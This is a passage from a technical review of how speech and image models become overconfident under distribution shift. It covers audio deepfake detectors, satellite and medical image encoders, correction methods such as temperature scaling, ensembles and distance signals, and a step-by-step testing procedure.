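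The four HuBERT encoders look underconfident on the same recordings. mHuBERT-Final was about 98 percent accurate, but its mean confidence was at most 0.884. A calibrated detector with that accuracy would have a mean entropy of no more than 0.098, less than a third of the 0.358 that Kulkarni and colleagues measured, so its higher entropy is not evidence of good calibration. A bank that sent uncertain calls to an employee would probably still be safer with this detector than with one built on WavLM, though the employee would review more calls unnecessarily.

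The results on ASVspoof 2019 support the claim best. WavLM-Base's mean confidence exceeded its estimated accuracy by at least 0.07 (at least 0.863 versus 0.792), and WavLM-Base+'s did so by at least 0.02. All four HuBERT encoders again look underconfident.

The results on FoR contradict the claim that mHuBERT is stable. The alterations raised every detector's EER to between 48.8 and 49.3 percent, which is close to chance, yet the detectors remained confident. mHuBERT-Iter2 was overconfident by at least 0.25, mHuBERT-Final by at least 0.20, and WavLM-Base+ by at least 0.37.

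Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the FoR result to an incompatibility between their alterations and the dataset's acoustic properties. This is surprising because they had selected their models using FoR's development data. All eight detectors had almost the same EER despite using three kinds of classifier, so a fault in preparing the altered files is also possible. Testing each alteration separately would help to explain the result.

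### How much depends on the assumptions

These calculations assume natural logarithms, the default in most software, because Kulkarni and colleagues don't state the base. If they used base 2, the evidence that WavLM-Base+ is overconfident would be stronger, because its mean confidence on In-the-Wild would be at least 0.893 and its gap at least +0.05. mHuBERT-Final would still look underconfident, with a mean confidence of at most 0.932.

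The assumption about accuracy is riskier. Confidence is the probability of whichever class the detector considers more likely, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, while the accuracy estimate uses the EER threshold. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, show how far apart two thresholds can be. They tested an existing XLS-R detector fine-tuned on ASVspoof 2019. On that dataset, its EER was 0.21 percent, at a threshold equivalent to a 0.993 probability of genuine speech. On In-the-Wild, its EER was 11.2 percent, which implies an accuracy of 0.89 at that dataset's own EER threshold. But when Zhou and Wang kept the threshold from ASVspoof 2019, the detector rejected 78.7 percent of the genuine speech and classified only about half of all recordings correctly.

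The same problem could affect the strongest result against WavLM. About 90 percent of the recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 test set are fake. If WavLM-Base flagged 95 percent of the fake recordings at a threshold of 0.5 but accepted only 20 percent of the genuine ones, its accuracy would be 0.875 even though it was a poor detector. Its mean confidence could then match its accuracy, which would remove the apparent overconfidence. A threshold error in the other direction would make the overconfidence much worse. The apparent underconfidence of the HuBERT encoders is uncertain for the same reason.

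Such a mismatch is plausible for RAPTOR because it is trained with a class-weighted loss, which changes the relative weight of genuine and fake recordings. The resulting probabilities can reflect a different share of fake speech than the test set contains.

The threshold matters less on FoR. *Towards generalisable and calibrated audio deepfake detection with self-supervised representations* (Pascu, Stan and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of FoR with equal numbers of genuine and fake recordings. If a detector's scores barely separate the classes in a balanced set, its accuracy will be close to 0.5 at almost any threshold.

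The EER also comes from the average prediction across the three altered copies, while the entropy comes from each copy separately. If averaging cancels some random errors, as it often does, the separate predictions would be less accurate than the EER in the table indicates, and the overconfidence would be greater. But if only one alteration badly affects WavLM, extreme scores on that copy could spoil an otherwise good average.

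### Which part of the pretraining could matter

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that WavLM's masked prediction objective, combined with large-scale English pretraining, makes it overconfident near its decision boundary, but their HuBERT-Base result makes this unlikely. HuBERT-Base is the same size as WavLM-Base and was also pretrained by masked prediction on the same 960 hours of English speech. Yet the alterations raised its EER on In-the-Wild by 1 point, compared with 14 points for WavLM-Base.

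The same comparison shows that an encoder can withstand these alterations without multilingual training data. Multilingual pretraining seemed to help on the original recordings, where average EER fell from 10.4 percent for HuBERT-Base to 7.8 percent for mHuBERT-Iter2. But mHuBERT was also pretrained on almost a hundred times as much data as HuBERT-Base, so the improvement can't be attributed to the number of languages alone.

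Extra rounds of training don't explain the difference either. From mHuBERT-Iter1 to mHuBERT-Final, the change in EER under alteration stayed small, and entropy fluctuated without a clear trend. More training data may have helped WavLM a little. On ASVspoof 2019, the alterations raised the EER of WavLM-Base+ by 10 points, compared with 17 for WavLM-Base, although the increases were almost equal on In-the-Wild.

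The most obvious remaining difference is WavLM's denoising task, in which noise or another voice covers the recording. This task could train WavLM to discard faint sounds that don't help identify the words, including traces left by a speech synthesizer. A detector would then have less evidence to use when an alteration hid the remaining traces. The task could also produce the kind of representational rigidity that Lehmann and colleagues observed in satellite encoders. Both ideas are speculative because Kulkarni and colleagues didn't compare the encoders' features before and after the alterations. WavLM and HuBERT also differ in details of their architecture.

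Results for other encoders provide little evidence that denoising is harmful in general. Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026), in *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested 20 frozen encoders, including WavLabLM, which combines denoising with multilingual data. Under babble noise and reverberation, WavLabLM's EER rose by 11.9 points, compared with 9.8 for WavLM Large and 10.4 for HuBERT Large, which was pretrained without denoising. XEUS, an encoder trained to remove reverberation, performed well in another comparison of frozen encoders. A direct test would be to pretrain HuBERT twice on the same 960 hours, once with the denoising task and once without, and fine-tune both models in RAPTOR.

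Model size can't explain the contrast within RAPTOR, because all six encoders have about the same number of parameters, but it may matter elsewhere. Pascu and colleagues compared frozen XLS-R encoders trained on the same speech and found that mean ECE over four test sets fell from 0.144 at 300 million parameters to 0.125 at 1 billion and 0.066 at 2 billion. For fully or partly fine-tuned detectors, *Scaling Laws in Model Fine-tuning for Audio DeepFake Detection* reports that larger models detect fakes better overall, but this advantage shrinks when the audio is corrupted or the language changes.

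### WavLM under noise, filtering and other corruptions

The benchmark by Ali and colleagues is evidence that WavLM is not generally fragile. They kept every encoder frozen, trained a small classifier on ASVspoof 2019, and counted WavLM Large among the most resilient encoders. Its EER rose from 2.3 to 12.1 percent under noise and reverberation. Encoders that learn by reconstructing or predicting the audio signal did much worse, with TERA and one version of Mockingjay reaching EERs of nearly 60 percent.

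WavLM Large's EER rose by 9.8 points in that benchmark, the same increase as WavLM-Base+ showed on ASVspoof 2019 in RAPTOR. The benchmark study treats this as resilience because even the best encoder's EER rose by 7.4 points, while RAPTOR treats it as part of a warning sign because most of its encoders barely got worse. The two studies also used different alterations, encoder sizes and training data, so their results can both be right.

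*From Scores to Evidence* (2026) helps to explain the disagreement. It reports the equal error rate (EER) of three frozen encoders under 24 changes to the audio. WavLM-large had the lowest EER under 19 of the changes and the highest under the other five.

| Change to the recording | HuBERT-large | Wav2Vec2-large | WavLM-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at 20 dB (mild) | 11.8% | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| Noise at 0 dB (as loud as the speech) | 31.2% | 36.0% | 47.0% |
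| Speed raised by 15% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Frequencies above 3.2 kHz removed | 9.7% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Frequencies below 1.5 kHz removed | 12.7% | 12.6% | 33.3% |
| Frequencies below 2.5 kHz removed | 20.1% | 25.1% | 71.0% |

The 71 percent EER is the worst result in the test. An EER above 50 percent means that the detector tended to give genuine speech higher fake scores than fake speech. WavLM-large seems to depend more on low frequencies than the other two encoders do. It would therefore look robust on a benchmark of mild changes but fragile on one that included severe filtering or loud noise.

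WavLM-Base+, one of the encoders in RAPTOR, also did well with background noise. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay, 2025) compared it with Wav2Vec2-base and MMS-300M, another multilingual encoder, at noise levels from almost inaudible to louder than the speech. WavLM-Base+ was the most robust of the three, both frozen and fully fine-tuned. Fine-tuning lowered EER by about 10 to 15 points at moderate to high noise levels, but the training recordings had added noise, so the improvement isn't evidence that fine-tuning on clean speech would help. The frozen detectors often mistook noisy genuine speech for noisy fake speech.

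These results, together with the mild effect of speed changes on WavLM-large, suggest that the simulated phone call or the change in pitch may have caused much of WavLM's trouble in RAPTOR. This remains a guess because Kulkarni and colleagues don't report the three alterations separately.

### Frozen and fine-tuned speech encoders

RAPTOR has no frozen version of its encoders, so it can't show whether fine-tuning contributed to WavLM's errors. The closest comparison is in *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection* (Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2026), which trained every detector on ASVspoof 2019 with three random seeds. The table gives the mean EER and its standard deviation.

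| Detector | ASVspoof 2021 DF | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR-53, fully fine-tuned | 6.3 ± 3.6% | 24.4 ± 6.4% | 27.8 ± 2.2% |
| XLSR-53, frozen | 29.0 ± 3.0% | 39.1 ± 3.7% | 39.5 ± 4.1% |
| WavLM Large, frozen | 9.7 ± 0.8% | 31.8 ± 1.0% | 32.1 ± 1.1% |
| XEUS, frozen | 8.0 ± 0.6% | 34.0 ± 3.0% | 16.7 ± 0.8% |

XLSR-53 is a multilingual encoder about the size of WavLM Large, and its frozen and fine-tuned detectors use the same classifier. Fine-tuning made XLSR-53 much more accurate on all three test sets. But frozen XEUS was more accurate than fine-tuned XLSR-53 on ASVspoof 5, and frozen WavLM Large was far more accurate than frozen XLSR-53 on two of the three sets. The choice of encoder can therefore affect accuracy as much as the choice between freezing and fine-tuning, but these results don't measure confidence.

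The fine-tuned detector's EER on In-the-Wild ranged from 18.9 to 31.4 percent across three seeds. This variation matters for interpreting RAPTOR because Kulkarni and colleagues give only one result for each encoder, with no measure of variation. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the WavLM and HuBERT families, because two WavLM encoders and four HuBERT encoders show the same pattern on two datasets. But it could easily explain smaller differences, such as those between the rounds of mHuBERT.

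### Where researchers have measured calibration error

Two studies directly report ECE for speech encoders, and both keep the encoders frozen. Pascu and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on ASVspoof 2019 for each of 11 encoders from the WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 families. These are their results for two pairs of similarly sized encoders.

| Frozen encoder | In-the-Wild: EER | In-the-Wild: ECE | FoR: EER | FoR: ECE |
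|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM base | 37.6% | 0.504 | 44.6% | 0.466 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 45.9% | 0.613 | 36.2% | 0.385 |
| WavLM large | 32.8% | 0.558 | 8.6% | 0.238 |
| XLS-R, 300 million parameters | 21.3% | 0.387 | 5.1% | 0.084 |

Of the two smaller models, WavLM was better calibrated on one dataset and worse on the other. WavLM large was worse calibrated than XLS-R on both, but it was also less accurate and was pretrained on about a fifth as much speech. The study doesn't include HuBERT, so its results can't be used to test the contrast that Kulkarni and colleagues describe.

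Much of the calibration error on In-the-Wild probably comes from a change in class frequencies and a displaced threshold. Fake recordings make up about 90 percent of the training data but only 37 percent of In-the-Wild. If nearly all of WavLM large's error came from overestimating the chance of fake speech, its average predicted probability of fake speech was about 0.93. This is consistent with Zhou and Wang's finding that the detector they tested rejected most of the genuine speech in the same dataset.

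A detector can also have a low ECE without being able to separate the classes, if nearly all the recordings belong to one class. On TIM, another of the test sets, WavLM large had an EER of 55.6 percent, so its scores were worse than random at separating genuine from fake speech, yet its ECE was only 0.029. About 98 percent of the recordings in TIM are fake, so a detector that confidently called everything fake would have an ECE of about 0.02. A useful comparison of encoders would therefore report calibration separately for genuine and fake speech, or use the same class frequencies in every test set.

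*From Scores to Evidence* comes closest to comparing the calibration of WavLM and HuBERT on altered speech. One of its tests uses 2,000 examples of self-voice conversion, in which software resynthesizes a recording in the speaker's own voice. Mean ECE was 0.443 for WavLM-base-plus, 0.470 for WavLM-large, 0.456 for HuBERT-large and 0.433 for Wav2Vec2-large. All four were badly calibrated, and HuBERT's error was between those of the two WavLM encoders. The test therefore provides no evidence that WavLM's pretrained features, before fine-tuning, make a detector more overconfident than HuBERT's. Voice conversion adds synthetic traces even to genuine speech, so the result may not apply to noisy recordings or phone calls.

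## What corrects confidence under shift and what does not

Engineers rarely have labelled examples of the shifts that will affect a model, so most corrections for overconfidence use only clean labelled data. These corrections can remove the model's overconfidence on clean inputs, but not necessarily the extra overconfidence that a shift adds.

### One temperature for every input

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number, $T$, and became a standard correction after Guo and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2017. The engineer sets aside some labelled data, leaves the model's weights alone and chooses the temperature with the lowest NLL:

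$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \mathrm{softmax}(a_i/T)_{y_i}$$

Here $a_i$ holds the logits for example $i$ and $y_i$ is its true class. At the best temperature, the derivative is zero, which gives

$$\sum_i a_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k p_{i,k}\,a_{i,k}$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the scaled probability of class $k$. The left side adds up the logits of the true classes. The right side is what that sum would be, on average, if the scaled probabilities were correct. When the left side is smaller, the model is too confident and $T$ has to rise.

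The left side depends on the labels, so we can't tell from clean data how far it will fall after a shift. In the earlier one-feature model, the temperature fitted on clean data is 1, but the head needs a temperature of 2 when haze halves the class means and 4 when the noise doubles.

Lehmann and colleagues summarize results from Ovadia and colleagues (2019), who found that temperature scaling works on clean data but often fails under even moderate shift.

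### Corrections on frozen satellite encoders

Lehmann and colleagues tested three corrections on their frozen encoders. For temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per encoder and dataset on 400 clean images and used it for every corruption. Under grade 3 cloud, scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the natural-image encoders.

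These averages combine larger changes in both directions. At the same grade, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of one satellite encoder, Prithvi-v2, by 0.066 and raised that of another, DOFA, by 0.043. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence everywhere, which helps under a shift, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. The effect under cloud therefore depended on whether each probe was overconfident or underconfident on clean images.

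Scaling looks more effective when measured by NLL than by ECE. Under the heaviest cloud, it reduced Prithvi-v2's NLL by 4.9 but its ECE by only 0.057. Raising the true class's probability from $e^{-12}$ to $e^{-7}$ lowers the NLL by 5, but the model can still be almost certain of the wrong answer.

For the second correction, an ensemble, Lehmann and colleagues trained five linear probes on each encoder from different random seeds and averaged the probes' probabilities. At cloud grade 3, this lowered the mean ECE across encoders by about 0.04 in the satellite group and by less than 0.01 in the natural-image group. For Prithvi-v2, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at grade 3 but raised it by 0.027 at grade 5.

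Five probes on one frozen encoder all receive the same features, so a corruption that causes errors in one will probably cause errors in the others. The probes in the ensemble also used a different optimizer from the single probe in the comparison, so some of the improvement may not come from averaging.

The third correction replaced the linear head with a Gaussian process. An ordinary head learns one set of weights, whereas a Gaussian process keeps a probability distribution over the functions that could fit the training data. Each logit then has a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$. In a two-class task, the resulting probability is approximately

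$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A mean logit of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 when the variance is zero and 0.86 when it is 10. The variance therefore acts as a temperature that can differ from input to input, and it can grow when features move in directions that the training data barely cover.

Under severe cloud, the Gaussian-process head roughly halved overconfidence with similar accuracy. But on clean images, its average ECE was about 0.108, compared with 0.036 for the linear probe. It also took longer to train. Lehmann and colleagues had to abandon their first kernel, the function that measures similarity between inputs, because it gave unstable results.

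Some of the improvement could come from lower confidence on every input. But the linear probes' average ECE under the heaviest cloud was about 0.50, and the new head halved it. That reduction of about 0.25 is more than twice the new head's clean ECE of 0.108. A fairer comparison would raise the linear probe's temperature until its clean ECE was also 0.108, then test both heads under cloud.

### Eight tasks with natural shifts

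Roschewitz and colleagues tested a wider range of corrections on 420 models, all with trainable encoders. Their eight tasks have between 2 and 345 classes:

- **Photographs and drawings:** two tasks test on unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, such as new kinds of animal. A third uses wildlife cameras in new places, and a fourth trains on photographs and tests on sketches, paintings and other styles.
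- **Medical images:** the shifts are new scanners for mammograms, new staining procedures for tissue slides, and combined changes of equipment, patients and disease frequency for chest X-rays and retinal scans.

The study covers six architectures trained from scratch and several fine-tuned foundation models, including the self-supervised encoders DINOv2 and MAE. Its results for foundation models are averages that include CLIP and similar models, so they mostly don't show how the self-supervised encoders behaved on their own.

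One set of corrections changes the training loss. The most successful of these combined label smoothing with entropy regularization, which rewards predictions that spread their probability. For an example with smoothed target $\tilde{t}$, the combined loss is

$$-\sum_k \tilde{t}_k \log p_k - \alpha H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the prediction. Roschewitz and colleagues used a smoothing value of 0.05 and $\alpha = 0.1$ on every dataset, because tuning these settings on the shifted test data would have given them information that an engineer wouldn't have.

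Among models trained from scratch, with no later correction, this combination had the lowest shifted ECE on seven of the eight tasks. On the two tasks with new subtypes, its ECE was half that of ordinary cross-entropy. Neither technique alone did as well consistently. Among the fine-tuned foundation models, the combination also had the best shifted calibration on six tasks, but it often worsened calibration on clean data.

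Once Roschewitz and colleagues applied a correction after training, the choice of loss stopped mattering much. No special loss consistently beat cross-entropy.

The most effective correction for a single model was to fit the temperature on clean calibration images together with pictures of textures unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues used about a tenth as many texture pictures as calibration images, and gave each texture picture an equal target probability for every class. The same texture pictures improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even for mammograms and tissue slides.

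A more elaborate method, energy-based scaling, gives each input its own temperature. It computes the input's energy, $-\log\sum_k e^{a_k}$, which is lower when the logits are large, and adjusts the temperature according to whether that energy is more typical of correct predictions or of errors and unrelated images. It was designed for shifted data, but it had no significant advantage over ordinary temperature scaling when both used the same texture pictures.

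This result is less surprising because adding the texture pictures can only raise the fitted temperature $T$. Their target gives every class the same probability, which always favours a higher temperature. In the earlier one-feature model, if the texture pictures make up an extra tenth of the calibration set and have logits of 4 or −4, $T$ rises from 1 to about 2. That value happens to be right for the haze that halves the class means, but it makes the model underconfident on clean data.

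With ordinary temperature scaling, the texture pictures lower the model's confidence on every input rather than helping it recognize a shift. As expected from this explanation, the correction often raised ECE on clean data, and the trade-off was visible on five of the eight tasks. A larger share of texture pictures lowers confidence further, and a tenth was a reasonable compromise on most datasets.

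Temperature scaling with texture pictures also helped fine-tuned foundation models, giving them the best average of clean and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks. A ViT-Base fine-tuned from DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, was better calibrated than a ViT-Base trained from scratch, so model size doesn't explain the benefit of pretraining.

### Ensembles of models that disagree

Averaging the probabilities of $M$ models can lower confidence but never raise it above the members' average:

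$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

An ensemble's confidence equals the average confidence of its members only when some class is the top choice of every member; otherwise it is lower. If one model gives class A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, their average is 0.55, even though both models may be very confident. Disagreement tends to increase under a shift, so an ensemble can become less confident even when none of its members do.

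Averaging usually improves accuracy too, so an ensemble of well-calibrated models tends to be underconfident on clean data. This helps explain why the order of calibration and averaging matters. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three randomly chosen models and found that calibrating each member before averaging gave lower ECE under shift than calibrating the ensemble afterwards. Calibrating afterwards was often better on clean data, probably because it removed the underconfidence that would have helped under shift.

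Fitting the temperatures with texture pictures often made ensembles worse calibrated, both on clean data and under shift, probably because ensembling already lowers confidence and this lowers it again. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, each given ordinary temperature scaling before being combined. These models differed in pretraining and often in architecture, whereas the five probes in the satellite study shared one encoder.

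Choosing an ensemble's members more deliberately can also improve accuracy. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combine a standard model, which is more accurate on clean data, with a robust model, which is more accurate under shift. On four of their datasets, the standard model is a fully fine-tuned encoder and the robust model is a linear probe on the same pretrained encoder. They set each model's temperature so that its mean confidence equals its accuracy on labelled clean data, then average the two models' probabilities. The method needs no shifted data.

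The calibration step prevents an overconfident model from dominating the average. Suppose that in a two-class task, the standard model gives class A a probability of 0.99 when it should give 0.7, and the robust model gives class B a probability of 0.8. The uncorrected average for A is 0.595, so the prediction is A. Correcting the 0.99 to 0.7 lowers the average to 0.45, which changes the prediction to B.

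| Average over 11 natural shifts | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The gain in the table is in accuracy. The members were still miscalibrated under shift, with an average ECE of 0.113 for the standard models and 0.068 for the robust ones. The signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed ECE, so if the averages cover the same datasets, the members' mean confidence was at most 0.778. By the inequality above, the ensemble's was too. The ensemble's mean confidence therefore exceeded its accuracy by no more than about 0.03, although errors in opposite directions could still make its ECE larger.

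The ensemble works less well when a feature that predicted the right label in training predicts the wrong one in testing. In one test, Kumar and colleagues trained models on bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appeared over water, then tested them on birds over the wrong background. In this and two similar tests, the ensemble was less accurate than the robust model under the shift.

### Training on images with less detail

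Zhang and colleagues instead change the training, using frequency-aware gradient rectification. They need no target data, but they assume that shifts mainly alter fine image detail. Each epoch, their method removes fine detail from a random share of the training images by coarsely rounding the high-frequency components, as JPEG compression does. This step alone can make a model underconfident on clean images, as an earlier section explained.

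To prevent that, the method computes two gradients. The main gradient, $g$, comes from the classification loss on filtered and unfiltered images, and the calibration gradient, $c$, comes from a smooth version of ECE on the unfiltered images. If following $g$ would increase the calibration loss, so that $g \cdot c < 0$, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g' = g - \frac{g\cdot c}{\|c\|^2}\,c$$

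The new direction is orthogonal to $c$, so a small enough step leaves the calibration loss almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the clean ECE was 0.115 with filtering alone and 0.007 with the full method. On corrupted images, the ECE was 0.098 with filtering alone, 0.186 with gradient correction alone, and 0.068 with both. The method increased training time by 18 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also fully fine-tuned three transformers pretrained on ImageNet. The table averages ECE over corrupted CIFAR-10, corrupted CIFAR-100, and tissue slides from hospitals not included in the training data. The middle column shows results with only the classification loss from their method, dual focal loss. This loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies correctly by a wide margin.

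| Encoder | Cross-entropy | Dual focal loss alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.128 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.115 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

Dual focal loss accounts for about 90 percent of the average improvement, and ViT-Small was better calibrated without the rest of the method. ViT-Small's accuracy on the tissue slides also fell from 82 percent with cross-entropy to 76 percent with the full method. An engineer fine-tuning a transformer should therefore try dual focal loss first and add the filtering only if it helps on a relevant shift.

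### Using unlabelled inputs from the shift

Sometimes an engineer has unlabelled inputs from the place where the model will run. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, show how to use them under covariate shift, when the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. They prove that a model keeps the same relationship between its predicted probabilities and the true ones if and only if

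$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[P(k \mid X) \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{shift}}[P(k \mid X) \mid S=s]$$

for every class $k$ and every set of predicted probabilities $s$. Here $X$ is the input, $S$ is the model's prediction and $P(k \mid X)$ is the true probability of the class.

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to a group of clean inputs. Half are easy, and its predictions on them are certain to be right. The other half are harder, and each prediction has a 0.8 chance of being right. The average chance is 0.9, so the model is calibrated on this group. If a shift raises the share of harder inputs in the group to 80 percent, the average falls to 0.84 and the model becomes overconfident. If the shift instead replaces every input with a new one that the model has a 0.9 chance of getting right, the model stays calibrated.

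The condition is therefore easier to meet than the aim of many earlier methods, which is to reweight clean examples until they resemble the shifted data as a whole. Each weight is how common an input is after the shift divided by how common it was before. If the clean data contain almost no cloudy images, the few they do contain receive very large weights and the result becomes unstable.

Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss. They group the clean and shifted inputs by the model's predicted probabilities and penalize differences between the groups' average true probabilities. The true probabilities are unknown, so they estimate them by training a second head on the same encoder with the labelled clean data. They report improved calibration on simulated and real covariate shifts.

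The second head is also the method's weak point, because its estimates must be accurate on inputs unlike any in its training data. If an encoder's features barely change when cloud hides a field, the second head's estimates will barely change either, and the loss could be close to zero while the model is badly overconfident. The method therefore seems better suited to shifts that change how often familiar kinds of input occur than to corruptions that destroy information.

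### Why abstaining doesn't catch confident errors

If no correction works, sending uncertain predictions to a person may not help much either when corruption is heavy. Lehmann and colleagues tested this on their frozen encoders by discarding the least confident 10 percent of predictions, and the improvement in accuracy shrank towards zero as corruption increased. For a few encoders, including OLMoEarth-Base and TerraMind under sensor noise, the remaining predictions were slightly less accurate than the full set.

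Lower accuracy alone explains part of this decline. If a model is right on a share $A$ of the inputs, its accuracy at 90 percent coverage can be at most $A/0.9$ (capped at 1), even if its confidence ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. At the study's average accuracies, the largest possible gain was about 9 percentage points on clean images, 4 under cloud at grade 3 and less than 2 at grade 5. A model that is wrong on 85 percent of inputs has to abstain on far more than 10 percent of them to avoid most of its errors.

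The excess area under the risk-coverage curve is better evidence because it subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would have. Its average rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.201 under the heaviest cloud. It reached 0.148 under motion blur, even though blur harmed accuracy much less than the cloud did.

Confident errors on strongly displaced images made up about 10 percent of all predictions across the two groups, and abstaining on low confidence misses them by design. Raising the temperature doesn't help much either, because in a two-class task it doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence.

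### Distance from the training data

The features themselves might reveal that an input is unusual even when the model is confident. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$d(z) = \min_k \sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of class $k$ in the training data and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features within a class. The distance measures movement relative to the usual variation. A change of 1 counts as 10 standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, but as only 1 where it is 1. Other methods use the distance to the nearest training examples.

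A Mahalanobis distance may detect changes that CKA misses, because dividing by the covariance magnifies movement in directions where clean features vary little. The satellite encoders could therefore have a high CKA but produce unusually large distances under corruption. Lehmann and colleagues recommend investigating such signals but did not test whether they improve calibration.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested density-aware calibration on natural shifts. This method adjusts each input's temperature using its distances to neighbouring training examples at several layers. It greatly improved calibration on mammograms from new scanners, had little effect on several other tasks, and made some corrections worse on tissue slides.

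These mixed results make sense because distance measures how unfamiliar an input is, not how much evidence it has lost. In the one-feature model, for example, haze moves many inputs closer to the decision boundary, where they look like ordinary difficult examples. No single input's distance would show the problem, but the distribution of a large batch would.

Distances are therefore most promising as an additional reason to abstain. They could catch some errors that the model makes with high confidence. An engineer can test this by comparing how many errors distance and confidence each catch at the same abstention rate.

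### A testing procedure

The following procedure works for both frozen and fine-tuned encoders.

1. **Separate the data.** Keep one clean set for fitting corrections and another for testing. Collect labelled examples of the shifts that matter most, from a different hospital or microphone for example, and add simulated corruptions at several strengths. If a simulated corruption helps to choose a correction, use a different one for the final test.

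2. **Measure the uncorrected model.** For each condition, record accuracy, the signed calibration gap, ECE with two binning schemes, and NLL or the Brier score. Report results separately for each class if the class frequencies change.

3. **Find out whether a temperature could work.** Fit one temperature on clean data. Then, only as a diagnosis, fit another on half of the labelled examples from each shift and test it on the other half. If the temperatures differ widely, no single one will suit every shift. If a shift's own temperature doesn't repair its calibration, the problem is more than the size of the logits.

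4. **Try the cheapest corrections first.** For a single model, refit the temperature with unrelated inputs equal to about a tenth of the calibration set. If there is enough computing power for several models, choose ones with different encoders, calibrate each on clean data and average their probabilities. Change the training loss only if these steps are not enough.

5. **Check for general caution.** Raise the original model's temperature until its mean confidence on clean data matches that of the corrected model. If both are then equally well calibrated under shift, the correction has only lowered confidence everywhere.

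6. **Test the decision rule.** Choose the cut-off for abstaining on clean data and leave it fixed. Under each shift, measure how many inputs the model still answers and how many of those answers are wrong. Then add a distance signal and see whether it catches more errors for the same number of abstentions.

7. **Keep checking after deployment.** Label a random sample of live inputs, including ones on which the model is very confident. With 400 labels and an accuracy of 80 percent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which is enough to detect a calibration gap of 0.10. If the gap has grown, use part of the sample to refit the temperature and the rest to test it.
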